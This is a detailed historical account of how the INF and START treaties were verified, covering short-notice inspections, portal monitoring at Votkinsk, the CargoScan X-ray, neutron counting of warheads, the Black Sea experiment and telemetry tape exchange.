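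Suppose an American team planned to land in Moscow at 8 a.m. on a Monday. The visit could run as follows under the deadlines in the treaty and its protocol.

| Latest or earliest time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sunday, 4 p.m. at the latest | Washington gave notice of the team's arrival, without naming a site |
| Monday, 8 a.m. | The team landed and met its Soviet escorts |
| Monday, noon at the earliest | The team chief named the site |
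| One hour later | The Soviets had to stop missiles, launchers and support equipment from leaving it |
| Monday, 9 p.m. at the latest | The team reached the site |
| Monday, 10 p.m. | The host's briefing ended and the search began |
| Tuesday, 10 p.m. at the latest | The search ended |
| Wednesday, 2 a.m. at the latest | The two sides completed the report |

The United States sent notice of an inspection through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, communications offices that the two governments had set up in their capitals in 1987. The Soviets then knew that an inspection was coming, but little about where. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Short-Notice Inspections*, a team landing in Moscow could choose among 72 bases and support facilities in the western Soviet Union. To be safe, a host that was cheating would have had to remove the evidence from all of them.

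Once the team had named a site, the host had an hour before the ban on movement applied. A host willing to break that ban too had up to nine hours to drive a missile away before inspectors arrived, though a satellite might photograph it on the road. To get inspectors to remote bases within the nine hours, both countries had to keep aircraft ready.

At the site, the commander spent about an hour briefing the inspectors on the site diagram, the number of missiles and launchers present, and any safety hazards. The inspectors could then split into groups of two or more. They could also post people at the exits to check every vehicle big enough to carry a banned item. Escorts stayed with the inspectors throughout, and the inspectors could telephone their embassy.

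The first American inspection, at the SS-20 base at Rechitsa in Byelorussia, was a baseline visit but followed the same timetable. The Federation of American Scientists records that Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley's team began its search at 4.01 a.m. local time on 2 July 1988 and finished about eight hours later. Kelley and the head of the Soviet escorts, Colonel Ivan Abrosimov, signed two copies of the report, one for each government.

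The report had to be factual. It named the site and listed the missiles, stages, launchers and equipment that the team had seen, with any measurements and photographs. The inspectors could note a question and the host could add comments, but neither could say whether the other country was complying with the treaty, which was for the two governments to judge. When a Soviet news agency asked an American team chief about his inspection of a factory in Sverdlovsk, he said he had no right to comment on the results.

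### What inspectors could not open

Inspectors could carry only equipment that the two sides had agreed on. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspection Team Composition and Equipment* lists measuring tapes, torches, compasses, tamper-proof seals, heavy-duty scales, two Polaroid cameras and a radiation detector for checking certain missile canisters. Only the escorts could take pictures with the inspectors' cameras, and they took two of each scene so that both governments had a copy.

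Inspectors at a base could see only the areas marked on its site diagram. At Cape Canaveral in Florida, where the Americans had tested the Pershing II, Soviet inspectors could see the old launch complex, the assembly buildings and the road between them. On the day of that inspection in August 1988, another Soviet team entered a Martin Marietta plant in Maryland that had once made Pershing launchers. A year earlier, Pentagon officials had been alarmed at the thought of Soviets inside the company's missile plants. Managers had since held mock inspections and briefed more than 4,000 employees on security and the treaty.

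Inside the boundary, inspectors could look into any building, vehicle or container big enough to hold the smallest item the two sides had agreed to count, such as a missile stage, but not into anything smaller. If a room was big enough, the host had to show that it contained nothing banned, and could do this by letting the inspectors look in from the doorway.

The rule worked well for missiles because a rocket stage is too large to hide in a small space. It also kept inspectors from seeing documents, electronics and other small secrets. But the two governments had to agree on exact dimensions, and in May 1988 they were still arguing about them while American senators held up approval of the treaty.

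On 11 and 12 May, Shultz and Shevardnadze met in Geneva to settle nine disputed points. Shultz then announced complete agreement, about 12 hours too early according to the Los Angeles Times' *Announcement From Shultz Was Premature*. That evening the Soviets asked to reopen one of the points. The rules written that afternoon would have let the Americans see a different, apparently new missile from the same plant as the SS-20, but shorter and wider.

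After working through the night, the negotiators agreed that the Soviets could ship these wider canisters from the plant if they were no more than 14 metres long. According to the Soviet figures, an SS-20 leaving the factory without its nose cone was 14.66 metres long, too long to fit. The 66-centimetre margin protected the Americans in case those figures were wrong, because an SS-20 would fit only if the Soviets had overstated its length by nearly 5 per cent.

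The Americans therefore needed to measure a real SS-20. The Geneva agreement let one team from each side pick a missile of each type at random and measure it. At first the Soviets said that they never took the SS-20 out of its canister because it became too unstable. Lajoie reports that they eventually took one out, separated its two stages, and let the Americans measure and weigh them with American instruments. Later teams used these measurements as their standard.

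The same talks exposed a mistake in an American map of an Army depot. The boundary included a major interstate highway, which the Army would have had to close whenever Soviet inspectors came. The Army wanted to redraw the boundary. The Soviets agreed, but in return they wanted to put some buildings at one of their own bases off limits. The Americans refused and withdrew their request.

### The inspection agencies and the commission

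In January 1988, Reagan ordered the Defense Department to set up the On-Site Inspection Agency. Its first 40 or so staff started work in February in a vacant office at Coast Guard headquarters. Early estimates were for up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. That summer the agency had 120 staff, but so many were abroad or out with Soviet teams that at times fewer than 15 remained in Washington.

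Lajoie chose each team chief himself. He had no time to prepare thorough training or guidance, so he wanted officers who knew the Soviet Union and whose judgement he could trust. The teams also included linguists, analysts from other government agencies, and soldiers from the American missile units that the treaty was abolishing. Before the first Soviet inspectors arrived, escort officers went to every listed site in the United States to check its diagram, and the agency rehearsed the visits. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Holds a Dry Run for Soviet Inspection of Missile Facilities* described an operation with 200 people in 19 time zones.

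The agency also had to protect American secrets. The FBI director chose one of the agency's three deputy directors, Edward Curran, who was responsible for counterintelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance* reported that counterintelligence officers would be among the escorts. Soviet inspectors had fewer privileges than diplomats, and American customs officers routinely searched their luggage. Each country could object to individuals on the other's list of 200 inspectors.

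These precautions could not stop inspectors from learning about the other side's forces. Someone who had studied the SS-20 from photographs for a dozen years could now walk around one. Lajoie said after the baseline visits that the United States now had "more knowledge about Soviet forces".

If inspectors saw something puzzling, such as a building that did not match its description, they first asked the escorts to explain it. If the answer did not satisfy them, they could ask for a photograph and record the question in the report. Officials at home then decided whether to raise the question in the Special Verification Commission, a joint body that met in Geneva.

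The commission resembled the one that had handled SALT complaints and also worked confidentially, but it had better evidence. A complaint based on an INF inspection could rest on a photograph and measurements that both countries already had, unlike the American complaints about coded telemetry.

Much of the commission's work concerned practical rules. Inspectors used provisional procedures until December 1989, when the commission completed a detailed agreement on equipment, transport and housing. According to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), the commission met 26 times in 13 years and the parties amended that agreement 16 times.

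### Results, and the sites that stayed closed

By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed all 2,692 missiles on their lists, including 654 SS-20s and 234 Pershing IIs. Inspectors from each country watched the other's missiles being destroyed. In the first three years each side used all 60 of its short-notice visits. The State Department later reported 851 American inspections over all 13 years and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successors, though these figures were counted differently from those in the agency's 1994 table.

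The inspections seem to have run smoothly. Team chiefs could agree with their hosts to extend a visit by up to eight hours, but none did in the first three years. In December 1988 Lajoie told a Latvian journalist that the Soviets were fulfilling the treaty "irreproachably". He was speaking in public as a guest of the Soviets, so his praise is weaker evidence than the signed counts.

Halsted, the former arms control official who preferred satellites, argued that the treaty needed so much inspection for political reasons, because years of accusations about Soviet cheating had convinced many Americans that nothing else would be enough. He had a point about the closed bases, where a satellite could see that the special shelters were gone. The treaty required each side to leave a destroyed base visible for six months, or until inspectors had been there. But no satellite could count missiles inside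 a building or measure the stages of an SS-20.

The longer a missile stayed hidden at a listed site, the more likely short-notice visits were to reach that site. If the missile stayed at one of 130 sites and inspectors chose 20 different sites at random each year, they would have about a 15 per cent chance of visiting the right one in the first year and 39 per cent over three years. The full quota of 185 visits over 13 years would raise the chance to 78 per cent. Inspectors could improve these odds by using satellite photographs to choose sites, but a cheat could also move the missile.

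Inspectors had no chance of finding a missile at an unlisted site, however many visits they made. Finding one still depended on satellites and other intelligence.

The treaty also made some missiles easier to see by satellite. For the first three years, each side could ask the other up to six times a year to display the permitted missiles at a base for road-mobile ICBMs. In practice, this meant the Soviet SS-25. Within six hours of a request, the Soviets had to open the shelter roofs and bring the missiles and launchers outside. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the Americans had used this right in the first year, but they could use it only at bases they already knew about.

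In the summer of 1988, American teams inspected Soviet missile bases in East Germany. If Moscow's later account was true, the East German army already had its own SS-23s. These missiles were not on the Soviet list, and the inspectors had no right to look for them.

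## How inspectors told a banned missile from a permitted secret one

The Soviets were still producing the permitted SS-25, which had replaced the banned SS-20 at some bases, and they wanted to keep its design secret. Both missiles travelled in sealed canisters on large road vehicles. According to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, the Americans had to be sure that nobody was hiding an SS-20 inside the slightly larger SS-25.

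| | SS-20 (banned) | SS-25 (permitted) |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Intermediate | About 10,500 km |
| Stages | 2 | 3 |
| Length of second stage | 2.87 m | 3.07 m |
| Warheads | 3 | 1 |
| First stage, canister and railcar | Similar to the SS-25's | Similar to the SS-20's |

Opening every canister would have shown which missile was inside, but it would also have exposed one of the newest Soviet weapons. The 1987 treaty gave inspectors no right to open SS-25 canisters at bases and let them open only eight a year at the factory. The two governments therefore had to find differences that inspectors could measure from outside. Missiles left the factory without warheads, so inspectors could use warhead counts to tell them apart only at the bases. At the factory, they had to rely on the missile's dimensions.

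### Living outside the factory gates

Each side could station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants for up to 13 years. On 2 July 1988, 24 Americans started work at Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people in the Ural Mountains. On the same day, 21 Soviets arrived at a plant in Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. Neither group could enter the plant it was watching, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. If the Soviets went 12 months without assembling missiles that resembled the SS-20, at any time after the second year, both sides would lose the right to keep inspectors at the other's plant.

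The Americans watched the gates in shifts, day and night, and patrolled the plant's 4.7-kilometre perimeter to check that nobody had altered the fence or passed anything over it. Colonel George Connell, one of their first commanders, told a reporter that he was "paid to be skeptical". His hosts were wary too. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who joined the team in 1991, recalled in a letter printed by the Federation of American Scientists that 30 people lived on about 2.5 acres. They had to ask a day ahead to go out, were often refused, and always had an escort.

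The treaty gave inspectors the right to weigh and measure every vehicle that left. In December 1989 the two governments replaced part of this system with simpler rules, set out in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which the Federation of American Scientists has posted. They stopped weighing vehicles at both plants and relied on size. At Votkinsk, railcars shorter than 14 metres and lorries with a cargo section shorter than that could leave freely. For any longer vehicle, the Soviets had to give half an hour's notice, say whether it held a missile at least as large and heavy as an SS-20, and open it.

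At Magna the size limit was much smaller, because the Soviets were looking for single rocket stages. Any vehicle that could carry something 3.25 metres long and 1.02 metres across had to stop and be opened. Soviet inspectors could look directly at missile stages and measure them, and in return they agreed not to install an imaging machine. Once the Soviets had had one chance to measure each type of lorry carrying nitroglycerin, those lorries did not have to stop.

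The 14-metre rule left a gap at Votkinsk. The Americans had to let through railcars under the limit, which were too short for a whole SS-20 but could have held either of its two stages. To exploit this, the Soviets would have needed another plant, hidden from satellites and informers, to assemble the missiles. Portal monitoring made cheating at Votkinsk difficult, but it could not rule out missile assembly elsewhere.

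### The X-ray machine

To scan railcars that did carry a missile, the Americans built an X-ray machine called CargoScan. A cable pulled the car past a narrow beam at about 18 centimetres a second. The inspectors needed to see only the second stage, which was 20 centimetres longer in the SS-25 than in the SS-20. Each dot in the image corresponded to 7.2 millimetres of missile, so the difference was about 28 dots and hard to mistake.

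The memorandum kept the image as small as this purpose allowed. The Soviets fixed markers to the outside of the railcar, and the inspectors could turn the beam on only between them. That limited the picture to 339 centimetres of the missile's length, which covered the 307 centimetres of the second stage and a small margin at each end. Within that length, the picture showed only two strips along the top and bottom edges, leaving out a band 139 centimetres high through the middle. The edges were enough to show where the straight sides of the stage began to curve inwards, and so how long it was. An image of the middle could have shown how Soviet engineers had shaped the solid fuel.

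The Soviets had several ways to check that the machine did no more than this. They put radiation detectors on the side of the railcar to record where the beam had fallen, and could measure the beam's power with their own equipment. If the image covered too much, the Americans had to erase it while the Soviets watched, then scan the car again. The Americans also accepted that if CargoScan broke down and they could not repair it within four hours, the missile could leave without a scan, unless the Soviets or some outside event had caused the failure.

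Agreeing on these details took a long time. The Americans declared CargoScan ready in February 1990, some 20 months after the treaty took effect, and American opponents of the treaty were already using the delay as evidence that nobody could verify it. Soviet officials did not accept that the machine was ready and raised questions about X-ray safety, joint procedures and the magnetic tapes that stored the images. Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, adds in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the Soviets also worried about what the X-rays might do to the solid fuel and what design details they might reveal.

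On 1 March a railcar with a missile inside came out of the gate, and the Soviets refused to let the inspectors scan it. Both sides agreed to move it into a nearby building, where it stayed for more than a week while officials in Moscow and Washington argued. According to Lifflander, the Soviet guards carried rifles but never pointed them at anyone, and put them on the floor while the two sides threw a toy football around. American newspaper columnists reported instead that the guards had drawn pistols on the inspectors. The plant's managers were worried because the Defence Ministry was charging them for late delivery. They put the bill at $27,000 and asked, half-jokingly, whether the Americans would help pay it.

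On 9 March the Soviets announced that the missile was leaving. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, protested and asked them to open the canister, which they did. The inspectors shone torches along the missile and saw three stages, so it appeared to be an SS-25. Two more missiles left that day without a scan, after the Americans inspected the railcars by hand. Secretary of State James Baker complained to Shevardnadze, and experts from both countries spent five days at the plant working out technical changes. By the end of the month CargoScan was in use.

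The United States called the episode an "ambiguity" rather than a violation. That was reasonable for the first missile, since the Soviets would hardly have left a hidden SS-20 under American observation for nine days and then taken off the lid. The Americans had weaker evidence for the other two. The dispute also showed the value of having a second method in the treaty, because inspectors could still get an answer by opening the canister when the two sides could not agree on the scanner. START later kept the American post at Votkinsk but dropped the X-ray images, according to DTRA, the Pentagon agency that had taken over the inspections.

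### Eight canisters a year

Until March 1990, the Americans could see inside a missile canister only by opening it. The missile stayed inside while the inspectors looked in from the end and measured its stages. They could do this eight times a year, and they chose the canister after it reached the gate, so the plant could not know in advance which missiles they would inspect.

Suppose the plant shipped 80 canisters in a year and ten of them held SS-20s. The first canister the inspectors opened would be innocent with a probability of 70/80. If it was, the second would be innocent with a probability of 69/79, and so on. Multiplying eight such fractions gives 0.33, which is the chance of finding nothing. The chance of finding at least one SS-20 is therefore 67 per cent. In general, for N canisters, d of them banned, and n openings:

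P = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(N, n) is the number of different ways to choose n canisters from N. With 80 canisters and eight openings, the results are:

| Banned missiles among the 80 | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 42% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 20 | 91% |

A cheat could not improve these odds much by spreading shipments over several years. If the plant shipped one SS-20 a year for ten years, inspectors would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one, almost the same as if it had shipped all ten in one year. Under a total ban, the inspectors would also need to find only one missile.

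Eight openings were too few to catch one or two missiles reliably. This hardly mattered by Nitze's standard of verification, but it did by Reagan's stricter one, which made the scanner much more important.

The arithmetic assumes that the inspectors chose canisters at random and that the plant's staff could never rule out another opening. The treaty year began on 1 June, so if the inspectors used their eighth and last opening in December, the staff would know that no more canisters could be opened until June. The inspectors therefore had to keep at least one opening in reserve until the end of May, even if it went unused.

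### Counting warheads through the canister

At the bases, inspectors used the warheads to tell the missiles apart. Some of the plutonium atoms in a warhead are always splitting spontaneously and giving off neutrons, some of which pass through the missile's canister. Three warheads give off neutrons in a different amount and pattern than one does. A simple neutron counter can record this difference without revealing much about how the warhead works. The Sandia National Laboratories paper *Radiation detection in treaty verification* describes this as the only check in the INF Treaty that dealt with the weapons' nuclear parts.

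X-rays could probably have answered the same question, but they would have exposed more. Fetter, Frolov and colleagues (1990) explained in *Detecting Nuclear Warheads* that high-energy X-rays of a missile canister can reveal the dense core of any type of nuclear warhead. This was not a concern at Votkinsk, because the missiles there had no warheads.

The two sides set a benchmark by measuring real missiles, rather than by calculating what one warhead ought to emit. In the summer of 1989 an American team visited one base with SS-20s and another with SS-25s. Under the memorandum's procedure, the Soviets presented nine canisters of each type and the Americans picked two. The Soviets then took readings with American detectors while the Americans watched. They measured at 57 points on a grid half a metre below the canister, and at other points above and beside it. Afterwards the Soviets opened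 one canister of each type, chosen by the Americans, to confirm that it held the right missile.

On a later visit, the inspectors chose up to ten points from the grid and up to four along the top of the canister. The missile passed if every reading was within 50 per cent of the SS-25 benchmark for the same point. Otherwise, the Soviets had to open the canister. Once the inspectors had measured every canister at the site, they could also pick one for the Soviets to open, regardless of its readings. This was more than the original treaty had allowed them.

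A margin of 50 per cent was tight enough because the test only had to tell one warhead from three. If the benchmark at some point was 100 counts, any reading from 50 to 150 would pass, while three similar warheads would give 300. Ordinary measuring errors would seldom raise a false alarm, but to hide an SS-20, a cheat would have to absorb at least half its neutrons at every point the inspectors might choose. The wide margin also helped the Soviets, because small changes in the design of the SS-25's warhead would probably not show up.

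The obvious way to cheat was to put a single warhead on an SS-20. The treaty banned the missile however many warheads it carried, but with a suitable warhead its neutron readings might have matched those of a permitted missile. Only opening a canister at random guarded against this. If one of a base's nine canisters held a banned missile, inspectors would find it only one time in nine.

### The Black Sea experiment

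That same summer, a private experiment tested a detector that could show much more. The Soviets wanted START to limit nuclear cruise missiles carried on ships, and the Americans said nobody could verify such a limit. The US Navy did not want Soviet inspectors on its ships, or any check that would reveal which ships carried nuclear weapons. The Soviet government wanted to show that detection was possible, so on 5 July 1989 it let American scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council measure a warhead on the cruiser *Slava*, off Yalta.

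Soviet weapons scientists objected to holding the measurement at all. In Columbia University's *Steve Fetter Oral History*, Steve Fetter, one of the American physicists, recalls that Gorbachev overruled them and that the measurement was limited to five minutes. The Americans ended up with about 24 minutes of data.

They put a germanium detector on the launch tube, directly above the warhead. Unlike a neutron counter, it sorts gamma rays by energy. Each radioactive isotope gives off gamma rays at its own set of energies, so the spectrum shows what the source contains. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) reports that the warhead contained uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the two materials that make nuclear weapons explode. The researchers also found traces of uranium-232, which forms only in reactors, and concluded that the Soviets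 had recycled reactor uranium into weapons. They estimated that the plutonium was about 96 per cent plutonium-239, slightly purer than typical American weapons plutonium. Low-energy gamma rays from the uranium had reached the detector, so there was very little heavy metal around the uranium.

They then tested whether someone could work backwards from the spectrum to the design. They built simple mathematical models of a warhead and adjusted the size and thickness of each layer until the predicted gamma rays matched the real ones. Many combinations fitted, because making one layer thicker could offset a change in another. The plutonium could have weighed from 3 to 6 kilograms, for example, and the uranium from 7 to 15. They concluded that such measurements could not reveal sensitive design information if inspectors took them at only a few places and for less than an hour.

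This conclusion is convincing for scientists working from public knowledge, but less certain for a weapons laboratory, which would know which combinations make a practical bomb and could rule out many of the others. The Soviet scientists who objected may have had this in mind. Whether or not the results were sensitive, the spectrum showed where the uranium came from and how pure the plutonium was. An inspector doesn't need to know either to decide whether a launch tube holds a nuclear weapon.

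Soviet scientists also tried detecting neutrons. Fetter, von Hippel and colleagues (1990), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, report that a large detector on a Soviet helicopter picked up the same warhead from as far away as 76 metres. The germanium detector could have identified the uranium or plutonium from only about 4 metres. The neutron detector revealed less about the warhead but could detect its presence from much further away, although it was also far larger.

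Fetter and colleagues suggested making the gamma-ray method safer for the host by building a detector that recorded only a few narrow bands of energy, just wide enough to show that uranium-235 or plutonium-239 was present. The inspector would not see the full spectrum.

### Measuring only what decides compliance

CargoScan and the neutron counters followed the same principle as that proposal. The two governments agreed on a feature that distinguished a banned object from a permitted one, and the inspectors measured that feature and as little else as possible.

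| Check | What inspectors learned | What the host kept secret | How a cheat might get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray at Votkinsk | Length of the second stage | Most of the missile's interior | Build an SS-20 with a longer second stage |
| Neutron count at bases | Roughly how many warheads | The materials and design of the warhead | Put one warhead on an SS-20 |
| Opening a canister | Number and size of the stages | Everything beneath the missile's surface | Hope that inspectors choose another canister |

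Combining the checks made each of these tricks harder. An SS-20 with a longer second stage would still have only two stages, which an inspector with a torch could see. But both sides still had to trust some things they could not fully check.

If the Soviets had passed off a doctored missile as a normal SS-25 when the Americans measured the benchmark in 1989, all the later comparisons would have been worthless. So the Americans insisted on choosing the canisters themselves and opening some of them afterwards, though they opened only one of the two SS-25 canisters they had measured.

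In 1988 the two governments agreed that American inspectors would measure an SS-20 outside its canister, which raised a similar problem. The Soviets did not want the inspectors to see how crews removed the missile or took it apart. Under the memorandum, the inspectors first searched a fenced enclosure to make sure it held no spare parts, then waited outside and watched the fence while the Soviets did the work. When they came back in, they weighed the stages and the empty canister, and the total had to come within two tonnes of the loaded canister's weight. The inspectors could therefore be fairly confident that they were measuring the missile they had chosen.

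The Soviets feared that an American neutron detector might secretly record more than neutrons, and the Americans feared that the Soviets might tamper with it. The Americans therefore brought three detectors, and the Soviets chose one to buy and study for 30 days. They could partly dismantle the other two, with Americans present, as long as they did no damage. Afterwards the detectors stayed in sealed American containers, in a store that neither side could open alone. Before each inspection, the Americans had up to four hours to check the seals and test the equipment.

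This worked because the detectors were simple enough for engineers to understand by taking them apart. American inspectors in Russia still used neutron detectors under New START, but to confirm that objects were not nuclear, according to *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018).

The hardest requirement was finding a suitable distinguishing feature. The Soviets had to disclose something about a secret missile, such as the length of its second stage, to keep the rest secret. The feature also had to be difficult to change. Lengthening a rocket stage requires redesigning and testing the missile, while removing two of its warheads does not require a redesign. Finding a feature that is hard to fake may be even harder for AI, because a developer can alter software without rebuilding anything.

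## How START opened warheads, telemetry and more factories to inspection

START, signed in 1991, was harder to verify than the INF Treaty because it let each side keep up to 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Once the INF ban took effect, any SS-20 was a violation, but nobody could tell from a START missile alone whether it put a side over the limit or carried more warheads than allowed. Inspectors had to compare what they saw with a list, while missiles moved between bases, went in for repair and left the factory.

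The negotiators' solution was to track each weapon from the day it entered the accounts until its destruction, an approach Mayhew and colleagues call the lifecycle principle. The two governments exchanged data on every weapon the treaty limited, told each other when one moved to another site, and checked samples of the data. Satellites could photograph every known base but not what was under a missile's nose cone. Inspectors could check a few missiles a year this way, and satellite photographs could help them choose where to look.

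### Twelve kinds of visit

The Heritage Foundation's *New START* counts twelve types of inspection and exhibition in the 1991 START treaty. The rules for most of them are in the treaty's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, posted by the Federation of American Scientists. The table groups the types by purpose.

| Visit | What it established | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Whether the first data exchange was accurate | Once per site, in the treaty's first months |
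| New facility | Whether a newly declared site matched its description | Within 60 days of the declaration |
| Data update | Whether the latest figures for a site were accurate | 15 a year |
| Warhead | Whether a missile carried more warheads than the treaty counted for its type | 10 a year |
| Post-dispersal | Whether a base's mobile missiles matched the list after an exercise | Up to 40 per cent of the bases involved |
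| Suspect-site | Whether a listed plant was handling mobile missiles | Each visit used up one data update |
| Conversion or elimination | Whether the owner had altered or destroyed a weapon as required | As needed |
| Close-out and formerly declared site | Whether a site had given up its role for good | After a site closed |
| Exhibitions (three types) | What each missile or bomber looked like, so that inspectors could recognise it later | At the start and for new types |

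For short-notice visits, START set the same deadlines as the INF Treaty for announcing a team, naming the site and stopping the relevant weapons from leaving it.

Bases for road-mobile missiles needed a further rule, because some launchers would usually be away. In a data update inspection, the host had 24 hours after the team named the base to return them to their "restricted areas", the small zones where their garages stood. The team searched one restricted area of its choice and the base's maintenance facility. FAS's *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects, Containers, Launch Canisters, Vehicles* also allowed inspectors to measure the garages to confirm that they could not hold more launchers than declared. An analyst who later saw the same garages in a satellite photograph would know the maximum number of launchers they could hold.

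A cheat could have used those 24 hours to drive surplus launchers into a forest, but launchers leaving a base when they should have been returning would have looked suspicious from above.

Exercises created a similar problem, because the missiles scattered and satellites could lose track of them. When an exercise ended, the host had to keep launchers from leaving any base that had taken part. If five bases were involved, inspectors could visit two, but the host would have had to explain a photograph of a launcher leaving any of the five.

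### How inspectors counted warheads

Inspectors counted the reentry vehicles on long-range missiles. Each of these cones holds a warhead and protects it as it falls back through the atmosphere.

Once a team had named a missile or submarine base, the host could not open closed silo doors, start removing the front sections of missiles or let missile submarines leave. The team leader chose a missile only after reaching the base and hearing the briefing. If it was in a silo, the host had eight hours to take the inspectors there, and they could use a satellite-navigation receiver to check that it was the right silo. If the host said that the chosen silo was empty, the team chose another and could send up to four people to look inside the first. If they found a missile there, the team could inspect it too, without using another of its ten visits.

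The US State Department's *Procedures for Reentry Vehicle Inspections* gives the next steps. Inspectors stood within about 50 metres of the open silo and watched its upper edge, so nobody could take a warhead out before the count. They looked inside the vehicles the crew would use. The crew could then take the front section to a separate room, which the inspectors searched first. While the crew removed the shroud, the outer shell over the warheads, the inspectors waited outside and either watched the exits or sealed them.

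Before letting the inspectors in, the crew could cover the reentry vehicles and the platform that held them. The inspectors could see the covers beforehand and measure any hard ones. They then had up to 15 minutes to look at the front section from a spot the host chose, no more than five metres away.

The inspectors saw a number of covered shapes. The covers hid the exact form of the reentry vehicles, their surface materials and the mechanism that released them. Inspectors could not tell from the count whether a reentry vehicle held a nuclear warhead, but the treaty did not require them to know, since an empty one counted too. If the host said that an object was not a reentry vehicle, it had to demonstrate this to the inspectors' satisfaction, though the procedures did not specify how.

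Ten visits a year could deter widespread cheating but would probably miss an isolated case. If one missile in a hundred carried an extra warhead, ten random inspections would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding one. The chance would rise to 40 per cent if one in twenty did, and to 89 per cent if one in five did. To gain a useful military advantage, a country would have had to put extra warheads on a large part of its missile force, with a high risk of exposure within a year or two.

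### Attributed warheads and real ones

START's limit of 6,000 warheads applied to attributed warheads. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START*, the treaty assigned an agreed number of warheads to each deployed missile or bomber, and the total was the sum of those numbers. A Minuteman III counted as three warheads even if it carried one, so an inspector who found one, two or three reentry vehicles on it would have reported no problem.

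By the end of the treaty, the attributed totals overstated the American force by a factor of about 2.7 and the Russian force by about 1.5. The last data exchange, in July 2009, attributed more than 5,900 warheads to the United States, while the Pentagon said the country had fewer than 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. The Arms Control Association put Russia's attributed total at almost 3,900 and reported that most analysts thought the real number was 2,600 to 2,700.

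Overcounting did not threaten the limit, because a country whose attributed total was below 6,000 could not have more than 6,000 real warheads on its missiles unless it overloaded them. But it let a country quickly and legally add real warheads up to its attributed total. A country that had taken two warheads off a Minuteman III, for example, could put them back. *START I*, an article-by-article legal analysis, notes that the treaty did not restrict what a country did with reentry vehicles removed from missiles. Mayhew and colleagues explain that past treaties did not limit stored warheads because nobody could use them in a surprise first strike. That is true on the day of an attack, but less reassuring if one side has months to prepare.

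Attribution also created an incentive to design a large missile, declare that it carried one warhead and add more later. For many new types of missile, the treaty therefore set a minimum number of attributed warheads based on throw-weight, the weight a missile can deliver. The minimum was 40 per cent of the throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on that type, rounded down, according to the treaty text posted by Equipo Nizkor, a human rights group.

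Suppose a new missile had a throw-weight of 3,000 kilograms and reentry vehicles of 180 kilograms each. The calculation is 0.4 × 3,000 ÷ 180 = 6.7, so the missile would count as carrying at least six warheads. If its owner declared only 2,500 kilograms, the result would be 5.6, and the minimum would fall to five. Across 100 missiles, that 500-kilogram understatement would hide 100 warheads. Inspectors could not measure throw-weight by looking at a missile in a silo, so the evidence had to come from test flights.

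### Telemetry and the exchange of tapes

START required each side to broadcast the measurements its instruments made during test flights. According to the Congressional Research Service, each side also promised not to encrypt these signals or otherwise deny access to them, and agreed to give the other side tapes of the data and the information needed to interpret them.

This removed the cause of the SALT II dispute, in which the Americans could not name the measurements they were missing without revealing how well they could intercept Soviet signals. Under START, the side testing a missile had to share nearly all its measurements from the test, so the other side could complain about a missing one without revealing nearly as much about what it could intercept.

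The tapes also filled gaps in the intercepts. A ground station far from the launch site picks up a missile only once it has risen above the horizon, and noise may spoil part of the recording. A tape from the country that ran the test could cover the flight from ignition. The intercepts, in turn, helped check the tapes, because a government that altered a tape could not know exactly which parts of the original broadcast its rival had recorded.

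The treaty made exceptions, letting each side encrypt or withhold data from a limited number of tests a year. The parties also gave less help with signals from the reentry vehicle. In 1997 they agreed to explain more of the data on the tapes, but left those signals out.

The parties repeatedly had to fix problems with the telemetry exchange. The US State Department's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995), which also includes later statements in the treaty's commission, shows them asking about incomplete tapes and poor recordings in 1996. They also exchanged acceleration profiles, which show how quickly a missile gained speed at each moment and help analysts calculate its throw-weight. In 1998 the United States said that where instruments had recorded nothing useful for part of a flight, it would fill the gap with clearly marked engineering estimates, following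 examples the Russians had supplied. An estimate from the side under inspection is weaker evidence than a measurement, so the other side's own radars and listening posts still mattered.

### Serial numbers and factory gates

Mobile missiles were hard to count because one SS-25 looks like another. If inspectors saw nine at one base in May and nine at another in June, they could not tell whether there were eighteen missiles or the same nine twice. START therefore required a unique identifier, in effect a serial number, on every mobile ICBM. Inspectors could read it at a base, compare it with the data the two sides had exchanged, and look for it again on later visits. A number missing from those data, or listed for a missile elsewhere, would point to an error or a hidden missile.

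Each country numbered its own missiles, so it could have put the same number on two of them. Inspectors would have discovered this only if they saw both missiles, or found one somewhere that the missile with that number could not have been. Inspectors also learned nothing from the numbers about a missile that never came to a declared site.

To detect new missiles where they were made, START extended portal monitoring to the plants that assembled mobile ICBMs. Each post could have up to 30 monitors. The US State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring* required the host country to declare anything leaving the plant that was large enough to be or contain such a missile, at least 30 minutes before it reached the gate. If the host declared a missile in a launch canister, the monitors read its identifier and measured the outside of the canister, but START gave them no right to open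 it.

At Votkinsk, INF inspectors had needed to see inside canisters because one declared to hold a permitted missile might hold a banned one. Under START, a canister declared to hold a missile already counted as a missile. The monitors worried more about large objects that the host said were not missiles, and the host had to prove this. It could choose how, such as by letting the monitors measure the object, weigh the vehicle or look inside. If measurement showed that a container was too small to hold a missile, the check ended without revealing the contents.

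START also narrowed a gap in the INF rules, under which a single missile stage could have gone unchecked in a railcar too short for a complete missile. At plants that made mobile missiles with several warheads, monitors could now check containers or vehicles for first-stage motors with their nozzles attached, but only up to five times a year, which was still a small sample.

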